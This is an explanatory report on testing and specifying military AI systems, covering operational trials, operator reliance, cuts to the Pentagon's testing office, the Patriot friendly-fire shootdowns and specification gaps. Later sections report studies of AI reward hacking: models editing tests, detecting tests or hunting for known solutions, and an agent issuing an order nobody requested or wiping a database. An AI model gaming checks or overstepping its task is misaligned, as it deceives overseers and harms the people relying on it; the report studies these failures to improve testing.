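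Engineers can formalise substitute rules, much as they restrict what software agents may do. A monitor could block any strike within 500 metres of a listed hospital, or any strike that an operator has not approved. Testers can verify both rules, but the first does not protect a hospital that opened last week and is not yet listed. The specification should therefore state who updates the list and how quickly changes must reach the aircraft.

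## Operational testing with real users and opponents

An operational test is meant to show whether a brigade will fight better with new equipment. A range trial can establish that a drone finds parked trucks, and a monitor can keep an aircraft above its altitude floor, but neither shows this. In an operational test, testers give the system to ordinary soldiers, set them a mission and have another unit try to stop them. This section continues the drone example, again with invented figures.

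### Building the test

The users should be typical of the troops who will operate the system. A manufacturer's engineer who has flown the drone for two years knows to circle back when haze hides a road, but a corporal with a week's training may not. US law bars manufacturers from taking part in operational tests, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the non-profit watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Testers must also maintain the equipment by the official procedures, so a bad manual counts against the system.

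The task should be the brigade's mission, such as stopping supply trucks from reaching the front over three days. If the soldiers only had to report trucks, the test would leave out everything that happens after an alert. It would also let the operator watch the screen without interruption, whereas in a real headquarters the same person also answers the radio, writes reports and gets too little sleep.

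The opposing force needs a real chance of winning and the freedom to change its methods. Suppose the drone finds 88 per cent of the trucks on the first day, when the drivers keep to the roads. On the second day they stop under trees whenever they hear it, and it finds 60 per cent. By the third day they have also covered their trucks with farm tarpaulins, and it finds 35 per cent. For a war in which the enemy has had time to learn, the third day's figure is a better guide than the 61 per cent average.

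This freedom makes the results harder to interpret, because nobody can rerun the third day with one thing changed. Testers can add scripted runs, in which the drivers follow fixed instructions, to measure the effect of a single condition. They also need a comparison with the brigade's current methods. If the brigade fights without the drone in the first week and with it in the second, any improvement may come from practice. Two brigades could each fight with and without the drone, in opposite orders and against fresh opponents. Even then, the 100 trucks in one exercise are not independent trials, because they share a commander, a plan and the weather.

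An enemy will also attack the radio link. Testers can jam it for a few seconds at a time, then for ten minutes, then for the rest of the flight. They may find that the drone stores its alerts while the link is down and sends them all at once when it returns, so the guns fire at trucks that left ten minutes ago. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI also requires survivability tests to include attacks on the AI itself. These include evasion, in which an enemy deceives the model into giving a wrong answer, and data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the data used to train or test it.

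Test ranges limit how much of this testing is possible. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, calls for more radio emitters, and more kinds of them, to reproduce the crowded signals of a modern battlefield. It also notes that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two validated models of enemy threats to test against.

### Measuring the mission and finding faults in the specification

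Testers should measure each step toward mission success as well as the final result. In the exercise, 100 enemy trucks enter the brigade's area.

| Stage | Trucks remaining | Share that pass this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the area | 100 | |
| Cross the camera's view | 80 | 80% |
| Model raises an alert | 72 | 90% |
| Alert reaches the operator | 60 | 83% |
| Operator reports the truck to the guns | 48 | 80% |
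| Guns stop the truck before it gets away | 24 | 50% |

The model met its 90 per cent threshold, but the brigade stopped only 24 trucks with the drone, compared with 18 without it. A perfect model would have raised the total to about 27. If the guns had stopped three-quarters of the trucks reported to them, the total would have been 36.

The specification is at fault here because it limits the delay on the radio link but not the total time between a detection and the first shell. Most of that time passes while a staff officer copies coordinates from one computer to another, a step that nobody had thought of as part of the system. The jammed link also revealed that the specification has no rule for old alerts, so testers can't mark the drone right or wrong for sending them.

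A test can also show that a requirement is too strict. Suppose the drone raises three times as many false alarms as the specification allows, but operators dismiss each one in seconds and the brigade stops just as many trucks. The brigade may then be paying for accuracy it does not need. To conclude this, testers have to know which requirement governs each stage. The 2024 manual suggests mapping the model's capabilities to the operational and system requirements, which makes it easier to trace a failed mission to a particular line of the specification.

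### Measuring how far operators rely on the system

The operators in the exercise reported 80 per cent of the military trucks in the alerts they received. Testers can't tell from that figure alone whether the operators trusted the drone too little or were busy. They need to compare what operators do when the drone is right with what they do when it is wrong, because under-trust means rejecting right advice and over-trust means accepting wrong advice.

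Suppose the drone labels each vehicle as military or civilian, and an operator accepts or reverses the label. If the drone is right with probability *q*, operators accept right labels with probability *a*, and they reverse wrong labels with probability *b*, then

accuracy of the team = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

The table shows four ways of using a drone that is right 90 per cent of the time. The operators would be right 80 per cent of the time on their own.

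| How operators use the drone | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels reversed | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Ignore it and judge for themselves | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Check it, but not very well | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| Check it well | 98% | 60% | 94.2% |

Operators who score 80 per cent alone appear to improve to 90 per cent if they accept everything from a drone that scores 90, although they contribute nothing. Those who check the drone badly also do better than they would alone, but worse than the drone would without them. A trial that compared only assisted and unassisted operators would make both groups look successful. Testers therefore need results for the operators alone, the machine alone and the two together. They can usually calculate the machine's result from its logs, even if nobody would let it work alone in the field.

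The team does better than the drone alone only if

*b* / (1 − *a*) > *q* / (1 − *q*).

A human check becomes less likely to raise accuracy as the AI improves. A drone that is right 90 per cent of the time produces 9 correct labels for every error, so operators who wrongly reverse 5 per cent of its correct labels must catch more than 45 per cent of its errors to raise accuracy. A drone that is right 99 per cent of the time produces 99 correct labels for every error, so operators who wrongly reverse just half a per cent of its correct labels must catch about half of its errors.

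An operator who lowers the team's accuracy may still be worth keeping, because some errors matter far more than others. If an operator wrongly blocks ten strikes on military trucks and rightly blocks one on a bus full of refugees, the team's accuracy falls, but many commanders would still want that operator. Testers should therefore report valid strikes blocked and wrongful strikes allowed separately, as with misses and false alarms.

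A good system makes few errors, so testers have little chance to observe over-trust. In a trial with 200 vehicles, a drone that is right 90 per cent of the time makes about 20 errors. If operators catch 12 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of errors they catch runs from 36 to 81 per cent. Testers can plant extra errors, but operators who see one every few minutes will be more alert than they would be in operational use. Longer sessions with a realistic error rate are better but expensive.

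Testers should also separate the results by condition. If the drone's labels are correct 96 per cent of the time in clear air and 60 per cent in haze, operators who accept 95 per cent of them in both conditions are relying on the drone sensibly in clear air but far too much in haze.

Under the 2024 manual, testers must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. The manual sets no pass mark for either ability. An examiner could test prediction by pausing a simulated flight near dusk and asking the operator whether the drone will flag the next truck. To test reaction, the examiner could make the drone start labelling every vehicle as civilian and time how long the operator takes to notice.

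According to DOT&E, surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. Logs of users' decisions are better evidence about reliance, because a soldier may write in a survey that she distrusts a drone and still approve every alert at the end of a long shift.

### What published tests have found

DOT&E's annual report gives results for all kinds of military systems in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. "Effective" means roughly that a unit can complete its mission with the system. "Suitable" covers matters such as reliability, safety and training.

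| Judgment | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The fall in effectiveness could easily be chance. If the true rate were still 53 per cent, we would expect four or fewer successes out of 11 in about one year in five. The fall in suitability is harder to explain by chance, since the same calculation gives about 6 per cent. Systems that do not fully pass are common. Three of the 11 were not effective and four were only partly effective, because they could not complete a main mission, broke down too often or performed badly in some realistic conditions.

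DOT&E also judged only 16 of 26 tests adequate, with six partly adequate and four inadequate, much as in earlier years. In some cases a service had fielded the system before any operational test, or had tested a different version from the one it fielded. Testing a different version is especially serious for a learned model, because retraining can change its behaviour.

These totals do not separate AI-enabled systems from the rest, so they cannot show whether AI does better or worse than older technology. There is less public evidence on individual AI systems than a full operational test would provide. The X-62A intercepts reported in April 2026 used a specially modified test aircraft, not a production aircraft in an ordinary squadron. Project Maven came closer, because users judged its models in operational conditions, but without a fixed pass mark.

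The Army's new XM7 rifle, which has a computerised sight, is a much simpler system, but its test result also shows the value of testing over a longer mission. POGO quotes the DOT&E annual report current in mid-2025, which found that the rifle and sight together had a low probability of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. Testers would learn little about that from an hour on a firing range. POGO also wants a test of whole squads, because soldiers with the new rifle carry 140 rounds each instead of the 210 carried with the old one. Measuring the sight's accuracy can't establish whether it makes up for 70 fewer rounds. In August 2025 DOT&E dropped the rifle from its list for operational testing and kept it only for live-fire testing.

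### Why Congress created an independent office

Congress established DOT&E in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an Army anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed in tests. The Senate voted for it by 91 to 5, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Congress added live-fire testing in 1986, after an Air Force colonel, James Burton, struggled for years to get the Army to fire anti-tank weapons at a Bradley fighting vehicle carrying its normal fuel and ammunition.

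The office reports to both the secretary and Congress. POGO explains that a programme cannot go beyond a small first batch, often 10 per cent of the planned purchase, until Congress has the office's report. But the report is not binding, and production of the F-35 fighter went ahead although the office had described serious deficiencies.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. His memorandum also ended contractor support within seven days and abolished all but one of the senior executive posts, Military Times (2026) reported. The office was back up to 45 positions by September 2025.

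GAO's June 2026 report found that the remaining staff were overstretched but that the changes had streamlined some processes. Military Times lists electronic warfare as one gap in the staff's expertise, which would matter for a drone whose link an enemy will try to jam. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months because work had stopped at the contractor that managed it.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. (POGO gives 251 and 152 because it counts only programmes listed for operational testing.) The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, since some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight.

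Coverage is much thinner on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on this route, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase oversight of them. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not report that any service had done so, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programmes in some form.

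The Pentagon's case rests on cost and speed. Hegseth's memorandum projected savings of $300 million a year from removing redundant work and functions that the law does not require. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a reasonable argument, because a brigade that waits three years for a fully tested drone has to fight without one in the meantime, which also puts its soldiers at risk.

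Critics reply that testing is not what makes programmes slow. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* says independent assessments have found that testing does not cause undue delay or expense. The projected saving is only 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget proposed for 2027. Senator Warren's office says that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation. A report to Congress on its effects was also overdue by then.

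The evidence so far shows that the cuts raised the risk of missing faults, but GAO did not identify a system that had reached troops with a fault the office missed because of them. This is only weak reassurance, because GAO warned about undocumented shortfalls, and an office with fewer staff is less likely to document them.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Responsible Statecraft reports that the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027.

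### Testing earlier, with the same independence

GAO's December 2025 report on modernising test policy partly supports the Pentagon's complaint. It found that testing often comes too late to help deliver equipment faster. It also found that programmes often start from unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about test results, and then attribute delays partly to the problems that testing uncovers.

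GAO compared the department's policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins (detailed computer models of a system) and collecting users' feedback throughout. The policies for urgent purchases and for software included some of these practices, but the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not.

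Under these practices, the programme would give an early version of the brigade's drone to a few soldiers and an opposing squad in the first year. This trial would probably reveal the slow copying of coordinates within a day, and fixing it at that stage might take a few weeks of programming. If the problem were first found in the main operational test, the programme might need a contract change after production had begun.

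The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Senator Warren's office says that by August 2026 the department and the services had addressed none of the 13. In November 2025, after GAO had finished its draft, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise test facilities and streamline test requirements, but also to reduce oversight of testing.

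Early testing is hard to reconcile with less oversight. DOT&E wants to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between company, developmental and operational testing. It plans for operational testers to join programmes early, help write testable requirements and gather data throughout, which takes more of their time on each programme. If the office lacks the staff to attend the early tests, they will still happen, but the people running them will mostly be those who want the programme to succeed.

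### The removal of public test reports

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that readers now need a Defense Department access card to read them. Officials said adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses.

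That danger is plausible, since a reader with 25 years of reports could see which faults recur and which the services never fixed. But the removal did little to prevent it, because POGO found that anyone who had the addresses could still get the files from the same website on 17 August, and it has published its own copies. POGO also argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report to Congress and public access to such reports.

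Congress can still receive the reports, so restricting them mainly hurts researchers, journalists, taxpayers and companies that want to learn from other programmes' failures. An earlier plan to restrict them, under the Biden administration, ended after public protest. This time, a defence official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future annual reports will appear only on the restricted site.

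## How a system can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing

In the brigade's exercise, the drone sent its alerts ten minutes late after jamming, but this did not break the specification, which has no rule for old alerts. Three sets of behaviour help to explain such a case:

- intended behaviour: everything the users would be content for the system to do;
- permitted behaviour: everything that would satisfy the specification as written;
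- actual behaviour: what the system does in tests and in the field.

An ordinary defect is system behaviour that the specification doesn't permit. A specification gap is a mismatch between intended and permitted behaviour. It does harm when the system does something that the specification permits but the users don't want.

| What the drone does | Permitted? | Intended? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
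| Finds 93 per cent of trucks on open ground | Yes | Yes | Works as wanted |
| Finds 70 per cent of trucks on open ground | No | No | Ordinary defect |
| Sends alerts ten minutes late after jamming | Yes | No | Harmful specification gap |
| Raises extra false alarms, which operators dismiss in seconds | No | Yes | Requirement stricter than users need |

Validation can reveal a gap in the specification, but verification cannot, because it checks only whether the specification permits the system's behaviour. A company normally repairs a defect at its own expense, while the buyer usually pays to close a gap, because that means changing the specification.

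A system can meet a requirement stated as an average while missing every target of a rare type, and this gap is easy to overlook. If one truck in a hundred carries a missile launcher, a drone that missed every launcher could still meet the 90 per cent threshold by finding 91 per cent of the other trucks.

### Conditions nobody listed: the Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects on its radar. In the Iraq war of 2003 its main job was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

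One was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), identified a chain of causes.

1. The computer recognised missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the Tornado's descent met them.
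2. The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted "friend or foe" signal. The most likely reason was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could not try the simpler unencrypted signal because it did not have the codes.
3. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other aircraft in the area.
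4. The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

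The Tornado's silent transponder was an ordinary defect that became fatal because a gap in the criteria and rules permitted a battery to fire at a descending aircraft that did not reply. Patriot's computer applied criteria that people had programmed, so this kind of gap can occur without a learned model. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. With tighter criteria, however, a battery might have failed to recognise a missile nobody expected Iraq to own.

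The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries faced only nine missiles and about 41,000 friendly sorties. With some 60 batteries deployed, the board estimated that there could have been millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. At one wrong classification per million, a few accidents were likely. The truck detector gave many false alarms for the same reason, despite its low false-positive rate.

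The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down on 2 April, according to FlightGlobal (2004). In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on the radar of a Patriot battery that had targeted it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

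The board recommended giving operators more control. This makes sense when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber missiles, but in a heavy attack the extra seconds operators take to decide could let a missile through. A better specification would cover both situations and state who decides when to switch between them.

### A score that training can exploit: AlphaDogfight

Nobody was trying to exploit the gap in Patriot's criteria, but reinforcement learning tends to produce systems that exploit any difference between the reward and what the designers wanted. This is called reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward without doing the intended task.

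DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019–20 showed how closely learned tactics can follow a scoring rule. Eight teams built AI pilots to fight duels between simulated F-16s. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the rule. The simulator fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance *d* of 500 to 3,000 feet:

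damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500.

A second spent aiming at the opponent from 1,000 feet away did twice as much damage as a second from 2,000 feet. The fight ended after 300 seconds, or when one aircraft lost all its health from damage or from flying below an altitude of 1,000 feet. The rules Pope and colleagues describe include no penalty for a collision.

Such a rule rewards flying straight at the opponent and aiming until the last moment. The winning AI, from a small company called Heron Systems, did this. It sometimes passed within 100 feet of a collision, the Center for Public Integrity reported, and it won 213 fights against other AI pilots and lost 16. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, attributes the result to quick kills as the aircraft met head-on.

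Human pilots avoid head-on gun attacks for good reasons. A Navy squadron commander explained in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that training rules ban them because of the risk of collision. The target is also in range for only about three seconds, so a human is unlikely to hit it. And a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

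DARPA wanted to know whether AI could learn to dogfight, and the winner fought within the rules. Some of its advantage might carry over to real combat, since human pilots don't practise against head-on gun attacks, and an air force might accept near misses from an aircraft with nobody on board. But the rules would have serious gaps as a specification for a real fighter, because they counted good aim as a hit, gave the AI perfect information about its opponent and didn't penalise collisions.

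The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, had a different mismatch. Its engineers gave the simulated aircraft ten times the normal health in training, to make fights last longer and give the AI more practice at shooting. In the final, Pope and colleagues report, their AI tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to get into a better position for the next pass. It scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's but from farther away, so each did less damage, and it lost. They suspect that training with the extra health led it to put future position ahead of an immediate kill. They think this cautious AI could make a trustworthy wingman, so the losing system may have been closer to what an air force would want.

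Designers can speed up learning with a related technique called reward shaping, in which they give extra rewards for intermediate steps that experts consider useful. DeMay and colleagues warn that this often encourages unintended behaviour.

DARPA closed some of these gaps before the AI flew real aircraft. Defense News (2024) reported that the simulated pilots had not yet been trained to follow safety guidelines or combat training rules. Engineers then wrote safety rules into the software, and in 21 test flights of the X-62A in 2022 and 2023 the human pilots on board never had to take over. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight. Pilots had already written down most of the missing rules, which is an advantage many projects lack.

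In a more famous example, which never happened, a simulated drone "killed" its operator for interfering with its mission. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a London conference in May 2023. The Air Force told The War Zone that it had run no such simulation and that the story was "a hypothetical thought experiment". Task & Purpose (2023) reported that Hamilton then said he "mis-spoke" and that the example came from outside the military. The story describes a possible kind of reward hacking, but it isn't evidence that any military system has behaved this way.

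### How often AI models defeat the purpose of a task

The best measurements come from computer programming, where a model writes code and automatic tests check it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered existing tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. A program can then pass only by breaking the instructions, perhaps with a special rule for 7.

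GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, passed 76 per cent of one set of impossible tasks based on large software projects and 54 per cent of another. It passed only 2.9 per cent of one set of simpler, single-file impossible tasks. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others instead wrote code that gave a different answer when it detected a test.

Strictly speaking, these programs were defective, because they broke the written instructions. But if a buyer accepts whatever passes the tests, the tests become, in effect, the specification, and the same behaviour can meet it and still be wrong.

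Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies:

- Stricter instructions, which told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent on one set of simple problems. On the harder projects, similar changes made much less difference.
- Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.
- Letting the model stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent on the second set of harder tasks. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

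The last remedy suggests that a military specification could usefully allow a drone to answer "cannot tell" when smoke hides a vehicle. Its designers would then have less reason to train it to guess.

Newer models still look for shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) blocked the internet, removed later versions of the code, and gave models 20 hard repair tasks from large public software projects. Nearly every model tried to find the finished repair instead of working it out. When searching the project's history failed, some searched its deleted records and then the rest of the computer. More models tended to look for the finished repair when the task was harder.

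Gui believes that the models learned this from training tasks that leaked the answers, but the experiment did not test how they were trained. Attempts also need to be judged carefully, because Gui's most serious category includes searches of installed software packages, which can be a normal step in some of the tasks, such as repairing a faulty package dependency.

Other studies report very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 0 per cent of cases for two Claude models and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of attempts on tasks in an early version of another test. These figures can't be combined into a general rate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not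 predict its behaviour in another.

Cheating can make a capability measurement almost useless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was estimating how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a human would need. The Decoder reported that the estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

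A buyer should therefore ask how a company obtained a reported rate. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says a sound report states what the researchers counted, whether the model could see the tests, how many independent runs they made and how they decided what was an exploit. It should also state whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. None of these figures measures how often a weapon would exploit its specification, but they show that a good test score alone is weak evidence when a model can influence the test.

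### Several models that pass the same test

A gap can also arise when nothing exploits a score and the model does well on every test image. Suppose a simple truck detector looks for two clues, a truck's outline and its shadow. Each clue is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the detector raises an alert if its score is above 0.5:

score = *w* × outline + (1 − *w*) × shadow.

Training sets the weight *w*. If every training photograph was taken in sunshine, the trucks have both clues and the empty roads have neither, so every value of *w* between 0 and 1 gives perfect results. The random numbers that training starts from may determine whether the company delivers a detector with a weight of 0.8 or 0.3.

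| Scene | Outline | Shadow | Score if *w* = 0.8 | Score if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in sunshine | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Empty road in sunshine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck under cloud | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 (missed) |
| Shed with a truck-like shadow | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 (false alarm) |

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data like the training data but behave differently in use. To choose between the two detectors, testers need scenes in which the clues conflict, rather than more photographs taken in sunshine.

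Underspecification matters for a contract because the company may retrain the drone's model, pass the same acceptance test and deliver a drone that behaves differently in the field. To check for this, the company can train several copies of the model from different random starting points and compare them on difficult images. If the copies disagree about trucks under cloud, the data and the test don't determine what the drone should do there. Agreement is less informative because all the copies may have learned the same wrong clue.

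### Intentions that cannot be fully written down

Engineers can add cloudy scenes to a test once they know that clouds matter, but no one could list everything that some intentions require. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for cases in which the normal conditions for fully specifying a system's intended function are missing.

Suppose an army wants an armed drone never to attack people who are surrendering, and its specification bans firing at anyone who shows a white flag. The drone could obey that rule and still fire on soldiers who surrender by raising their hands or dropping their weapons, or on a soldier too badly wounded to do either. Each rule also needs exceptions, because an enemy who learns that the drone never fires at white flags may attack under one. Human sentries can work from a short order because they understand the rest from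 training, law and common sense, but a drone's specification has to state it.

A buyer can reduce a semantic gap by giving the system a narrower job, such as guarding an area with no people on foot, or by leaving the difficult judgment to a person. With either option, the army loses some of what it hoped to gain from automation, but adding more rules instead may give a false impression that the gap has closed.

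The car industry has a standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the dangers that remain when every part works as designed. For example, a car might brake hard on a motorway because its camera mistakes a bicycle on the rack of the car ahead for a cyclist. The car behind may then crash into it, even though no part has broken. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 treats insufficient specification and insufficient performance as separate possible causes of harm.

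Engineers who follow the standard look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. For Patriot, one such condition would have been a friendly aircraft descending towards the battery with a transponder that was not replying. The engineers then change the function or restrict its use, and test for dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified.

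Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps* that AI and greater automation in open environments make safety assurance uncertain, particularly for this class of risk. Assurance is harder still for military systems, because an enemy will deliberately create conditions that the designers did not anticipate.

### Finding gaps before fielding

Hazard analysis starts with an outcome to avoid, such as a battery shooting down a friendly aircraft. Analysts ask how it could happen even if the battery worked as specified. For each command, such as "fire", they consider what would follow if the system gave it wrongly, failed to give it, or gave it too early or too late. A friendly aircraft could fit the missile criteria if it were descending, and it could fail to answer if its transponder lost power. Analysts would therefore propose requiring a cockpit warning whenever the transponder fails.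 After the accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended such a warning for the Tornado.

The method depends on what the analysts can imagine, and it helps only if somebody acts on the results. Exercises had shown well before 2003 that the encrypted identification system performed poorly. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never produced enough support to fix it properly.

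In adversarial testing, a separate team tries to satisfy the specification while defeating its purpose. The programme office could ask this team to design the worst drone that would still pass. The team might propose one that misses every missile launcher, or one that detects every truck but reports it an hour later. Both designs take almost no effort to invent and would expose gaps in the specification before the company built anything.

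The team can also adapt the idea of an impossible task by editing the trucks out of some images but leaving the tyre tracks, dust and file names. A detector that still reported trucks in those images would be relying on other cues. However, if the team finds no exploit, it may have looked in the wrong place, and the results of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* suggest that a system's good behaviour in one test is poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

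Testers also need to review successes, especially surprising ones, because they normally investigate only failures. A speaker at the AlphaDogfight Trials, quoted by The Next Web (2020), suggested that the winning AI might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" in the simulator. Testers can write down the expected result before the test, then investigate any score well above it and a random sample of ordinary passes. MIRI describes a review of this kind by Cursor, which makes programming tools. Cursor used another model to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and it classified 63 per cent of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution.

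Such reviews take time, and automatic reviewers miss a lot. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on simple problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on complex ones. Reviewers may also reject a useful new tactic because no human would have tried it, so they need experienced users to help judge whether a result serves the mission. Some gaps in a specification produce no surprising success to investigate. Patriot's nine missile engagements went much as the Army had hoped, and reviewing them would not have revealed the danger to the Tornado.

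## Language models and agents whose behaviour cannot be listed in advance

Hazard analysts can examine a Patriot battery's commands one by one because there are only a few, but they cannot do this for a general-purpose language model, which accepts almost any request in ordinary language. A brigade's staff might use the same model to summarise patrol reports, draft an order and compare three river crossings. Nobody wrote requirements for these jobs when the company built the model, and the staff will think of more.

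A writer can still specify a single job. For the patrol reports, a requirement that testers can check might read, "In at least 99 per cent of summaries, every number and place name shall match the report, and no contact with the enemy shall be missing." The river crossings are harder, since two good staff officers may disagree about the best one. A buyer who specifies 50 jobs can't be certain how the model will perform on a 51st, although its answer will be just as fluent.

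Published tests do little to fill the gap. According to *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, studies that benchmark language models (score them on a standard set of tasks) rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. CSIS recommends testing a model as an army would test a junior staff officer, on whether it can interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. It also recommends "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without the AI. An uplift study of the river crossings would not need a single right answer, but it would need many staffs, and experienced officers to judge their plans. The comparison with a junior officer is limited, because an army works with the same officer for years, while a company may replace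 its model within months.

### Judging the whole course of action

An agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, use tools such as databases and email, and keep a memory. Before it answers, it takes a series of steps, which researchers call a trajectory. Suppose a brigade asks an agent to find a bridge that can carry its tanks, and testers run the task three times.

| Run | What the agent does | Answer |
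|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the engineers' latest survey | Bridge B |
| 2 | Reads a survey from before the war, which happens to give the same figure | Bridge B |
| 3 | Reads the latest survey, then emails the engineers an order to close the bridge to other traffic | Bridge B |

Bridge B is correct, so a tester who marks only the answers passes all three runs. But the method in run 2 would have sent tanks onto the bridge even if shelling had weakened it, and in run 3 the agent issued an order that nobody had requested. Some side effects cannot be undone. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) mentions a company whose agent wiped a live production database.

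Longer tasks are much harder to test. An agent that can take any of 10 actions at each step has 100,000 possible paths after five steps and 10 billion after ten. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the agent will complete a 50-step task without error only about 60 per cent of the time. The real success rate could be higher, because the agent may notice and correct a mistake, or lower, because one early mistake can spoil every later step. Testers therefore have to measure success on whole tasks, because they cannot work it out from single steps.

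### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

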